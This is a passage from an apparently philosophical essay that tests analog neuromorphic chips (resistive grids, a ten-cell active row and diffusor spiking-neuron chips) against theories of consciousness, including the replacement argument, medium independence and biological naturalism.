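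"Log-domain" means that the voltages on the chip are logarithms of u and v, so u and v can vary over several factors of ten. The coupling follows the diffusion equation. Separate circuits respond to the voltage difference between neighbouring cells and supply the corresponding currents, whereas in a diffusor charge moves directly from cell to cell.

The chip had ten cells in a row, and different settings produced three kinds of behaviour:

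- **Travelling wave.** Each cell has one stable resting state. After a disturbance to the first cell, every cell in turn became active and returned to rest. The wave reached the tenth cell in about 0.9 milliseconds.
- **Trigger wave.** Each cell has two stable states. The first cell switched, and the rest followed and stayed switched. The change took about 0.5 milliseconds to pass from the second cell to the tenth.
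- **Oscillation.** A cell has no stable resting state, so it cycles indefinitely whatever state it starts in.

In a passive chain with a space constant of 2 nodes, a signal would fall to about 1% of its starting value over the same nine steps. The travelling wave does not fade, because each cell renews it. In simulations, waves survived random differences of 20% between cells, so ordinary transistor mismatch would not necessarily destroy them.

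Each cell measures 116 by 227 micrometres, so the wave travels at about 1 to 2 metres per second, depending on which way the cells lie. Lowering the bias currents slows every process on the chip, so a user could slow the wave to the 0.1 metres per second of waves in hippocampal slices.

According to Dror and colleagues, the neuroscientist Buonomano holds that consciousness needs activity that unfolds continuously in real time, and that a digital computer fails because someone can pause it without affecting the computation. Nobody could pause the wave-producing chip this way, because charge would leak from its capacitors. But someone could slow it a thousandfold and get the same wave. Buonomano would have to say whether a rhythm that takes an hour instead of a few seconds still meets his condition.

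The chip clearly passes the test that a passive grid fails, but it fits Godfrey-Smith's full description less well. A travelling wave of this kind is more like a spike running along a nerve fibre than a slow rhythm spread across the brain. The oscillating setting is a better match, but the published measurement shows the cycle of a single cell, not a rhythm shared by the row. Even a shared rhythm would prove little by itself, since, as Godfrey-Smith points out, pendulum clocks also synchronise.

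This chip partly meets his requirement for membranes. A cell's capacitor stores charge, as a membrane does, and its nonlinear circuit passes a current that depends on voltage, as ion channels do. But a membrane also separates the inside of a living cell from an outside whose potential varies, and this chip has no such outside. The sizes of its capacitors affect its timing, but as in a passive grid, the physical layout of the row does not. A chip under salt solution would do better on both counts, because it has a fluid outside its cells and its layout matters.

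### Chips of spiking neurons

The spiking neurons in a diffusor chip interact through both spikes and spreading currents, so the chip has the mixture of activity that the row of ten cells lacks. It can also produce shared rhythms.

In the loop between spikes and currents, however, a neuron's voltage can affect its neighbours only by causing a spike, and the rhythms Godfrey-Smith describes come largely from voltage changes too small to cause one. A designer could add a second set of diffusors that connects the neurons' own membrane nodes, much like gap junctions. Small voltage changes would then pass between neurons in both directions.

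| Condition | Passive grid | Row of ten active cells | Diffusor neuron chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Produces its own rhythm | No | Yes | Yes, with the help of a digital spike network |
| Combines spikes with slower continuous activity | No | No | Yes |
| Lets small voltage changes in one cell affect the next | Yes | Yes | No |
| Has scales that cannot be separated | No | No | No |
| Changes its own connections through its activity | No | No | No |

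All three devices fail the condition on scales because engineers designed them to follow simple equations. A user can set the space constant of a grid without knowing anything about the charge inside its transistors. Braindrop separates users further from such physical details, since they work only with equations.

The best hardware example of inseparable scales may be the tone-detecting circuit that the Sussex group evolved. Its unconnected components affected how it worked, so nobody could have rebuilt it from its wiring diagram and expected the same result. The memristor grid that Gelencsér and colleagues simulated, whose links adapt to the image, comes closest to meeting the last condition in the table.

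### Replacing the grid with a digital filter

Suppose a diffusor neuron chip is producing a rhythm, and an engineer replaces its grid with a digital filter. The filter measures the current entering at each point, calculates what the grid would have delivered to each neuron, and supplies that current at the same moment.

A filter could feasibly reproduce the grid's behavior. If the grid had links of 10 megohms and nodes of 1 picofarad, charge would take about 10 microseconds to pass from node to node, so a filter that updated every node once per microsecond would follow it closely. For 4,096 nodes, the filter would need to perform about 20 billion multiplications per second.

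The filter also needs only limited precision. In a neuron whose voltage rises by 0.1 millivolts per millisecond, the grid's thermal noise of 64 microvolts shifts a spike by about 0.6 milliseconds. A filter with errors smaller than this noise would disturb spike timing less than the grid did.

A functionalist would conclude that if the chip was conscious before, it still is, because its organisation is the same. Every neuron still receives the same currents and fires at the same times. Shiller (2023), in *Implementational Considerations for Digital Consciousness*, cautions that a computer might implement the right organisation in the wrong way, so some functionalists might still want to know how the filter works inside.

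Godfrey-Smith has answered a similar argument about replacing brain cells one at a time with artificial ones. In his view, no artificial cell does exactly what the original did. Functional similarity comes in degrees, and changing the timing by a millisecond slightly changes what the system does. Many small changes could add up, so there is no reason to assume that experience would stay the same throughout. Block objects instead that even perfectly unchanged behaviour would not show that experience was unchanged, because that is the point in dispute.

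David Chalmers, who developed the replacement argument in detail, replied to Godfrey-Smith that neurons are noisy, so a replacement that stays within a neuron's normal range of variation is as good as the original. Godfrey-Smith responded that the noise is part of how living cells work. A neuron's activity also keeps changing how it will respond in future, so small differences between the neuron and its replacement would accumulate.

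This is a strong reply for brain cells. In *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence*, Campero, Shiller and colleagues (2025) report a related argument by the philosopher Rosa Cao that an artificial neuron would have to respond to many chemicals, in ways that depend on its history, while constantly modifying its own connections. A passive grid does none of this. If the grid settles in 1 millisecond, less than 0.01% of an error remains after 10 milliseconds, so errors in the grid itself do not accumulate. A slightly shifted spike could still alter the later activity of the whole network, but thermal noise would cause the same kind of divergence between two runs of the original chip.

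Godfrey-Smith could distinguish the filter from the grid by what happens inside each. In the grid, current flows from node to node and a continuous pattern of voltage extends across the chip. The filter only models this pattern with numbers in a memory. But the rhythms he has in mind are movements of charge across membranes, and the silicon neurons still charge and discharge in rhythm after the swap. The engineer would have to replace the neurons too for the whole rhythm to become a model. The grid therefore seems to matter less under Godfrey-Smith's conditions than the cells it connects.

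Milinkovic and Aru have a stronger reason to object, since replacing the grid would put a digital procedure with fixed steps in the loop between spikes and continuous currents. But the swap is easy only because the grid's behaviour could already be reduced to a single equation, so the grid failed their condition on scales even before the swap.

### Does computation depend on its medium?

The replacement case leads to a wider dispute about medium independence. Something is medium-independent if different physical media can implement it. For example, sound, light or electricity can carry Morse code.

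In *The Case Against Medium Independence* (The Brains Blog, 2024), the philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta argues that medium independence is never the efficient way to process information, because it leaves much of a system's physical capacity unused. Nervous systems face strict limits on energy, so evolution should have favoured processing that uses the particular properties of living cells.

Neal Anderson and Gualtiero Piccinini replied on The Brains Blog that energy efficiency belongs to a particular implementation and not to the computation. Unlike its speed, heat and size, the problem a circuit solves does not depend on what it is made of, and they think this is true of analog as well as digital computation. The resistive grid is a good example of their point, because voltage in a closely spaced grid obeys the same equation as heat in a thin metal plate that loses warmth to the air, or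 a chemical that diffuses and decays. Any of these media could compute the same weighted average.

The philosopher Corey Maley disputes this. He argues, among other things, that analog computation depends on its medium because different media carry out a basic analog operation, such as integration, by different mechanisms. Anderson and Piccinini say the conclusion doesn't follow, because the media still perform the same operation.

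Maley (2023), in *Medium Independence and the Failure of the Mechanistic Account of Computation*, also criticizes the theory behind their position. According to Piccinini, a physical system computes if it has the function of processing medium-independent quantities according to a rule, and a rule is any mapping from inputs and internal states to outputs. Maley points out that a rotating lawn sprinkler follows a rule in this sense, so the theory has to rely mostly on medium independence to distinguish computers from other machines. He argues that medium independence can't do this, because on one reading too many things count as computers, and on the other nobody can show that a brain computes without first assuming that it does.

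Maley's account of analog representation gives a clearer reason to think that the digital filter changes something. As Campero and colleagues explain it, an analog representation is a physical quantity that grows and shrinks with the quantity it stands for. A node voltage in a silicon retina, for example, rises with the average brightness nearby. The filter stores the same average as digits, encoded in voltages that do not rise and fall with it. The neurons may therefore receive identical currents, but the information reaches them through a different kind of representation.

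Campero and colleagues also mention equations that an analog device could solve but a digital computer could not. If consciousness depended on one of these equations, a digital computer could not substitute for the analog device, but a digital computer can solve the grid's equation.

Anderson and Piccinini's account of computation does not imply functionalism about consciousness. They argue that consciousness has aspects that are not computational, and that reproducing neural computation, rather than simulating it, requires neuromorphic chips. Someone could therefore agree that the grid and the filter perform the same computation and still think that only the grid has the physical activity consciousness needs.

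### Energy, chemistry and life

Engineers could design a chip to have rhythms, links between silicon membranes, and connections that change with use. The energy condition is harder to meet, because engineers normally try to keep a chip's power supply constant. Neurotrope1's poor power supply did vary, but only by accident.

A designer could make each neuron's activity depend on its energy from moment to moment by giving it a small store of charge and a threshold that rises as the store empties. Suppose that each spike uses 5% of a full store and that an empty store refills with a time constant of 1 second. At 10 spikes per second the store would settle at half full, and the neuron could not sustain more than 20 spikes per second. Such a design might satisfy Milinkovic, who allows that the grounding could be energetic in a general sense and not strictly metabolic.

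A resistive grid would not satisfy the neuroscientist Anil Seth, who considers in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* whether AI could be conscious as well as intelligent. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026), which Seth co-wrote, describes his view that consciousness is closely connected with keeping a body alive. On this view, the brain constantly predicts the body's internal state, such as its heart rate and glucose level, to keep that state within safe limits, and feelings are how these predictions appear in experience. A chip with charge stores has an internal state, its charge level, that can fall, but the chip does nothing to find more power, and running out does it no lasting harm.

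*From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) sets a stricter condition, that the system as a whole must maintain itself and have a stake in its own survival. By that standard, even living neurons would not make a computer conscious, and none of the changes to the grid, the neurons or the surrounding fluid would help.

Chandaria and colleagues report Block's suggestion that consciousness may require signals that alternate between electrical and chemical form. A resistive grid is purely electrical, so it would not meet this condition. Comb jellies, which may have been the first animals, have an almost purely electrical nervous system at one stage of life, and their line has not produced strong candidates for consciousness. But they differ from other animals in many ways, so this is weak evidence that consciousness requires chemical signals. Godfrey-Smith suggests another explanation for chemical synapses,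 that they make it easier for a nervous system to rewire itself through experience. Block does not insist on the particular ions that brains use, so a device with artificial chemical synapses might meet his condition without being alive.

The conditions set by Seth and *From Maps to Metabolism* are the hardest to meet with a chip. As Chandaria and colleagues note, a functionalist would answer that self-maintenance may only be part of how evolution happened to produce consciousness. If self-maintenance is essential, how lifelike an artificial system must be depends on how strictly one defines the term. A robot that sought out power and replaced its faulty circuits would maintain itself in one sense, but enactivists, who think that minds arise from the activity of living things, require a system to produce its own parts, as a cell does. A grid's transistors are made in a factory, and the grid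 cannot replace them.
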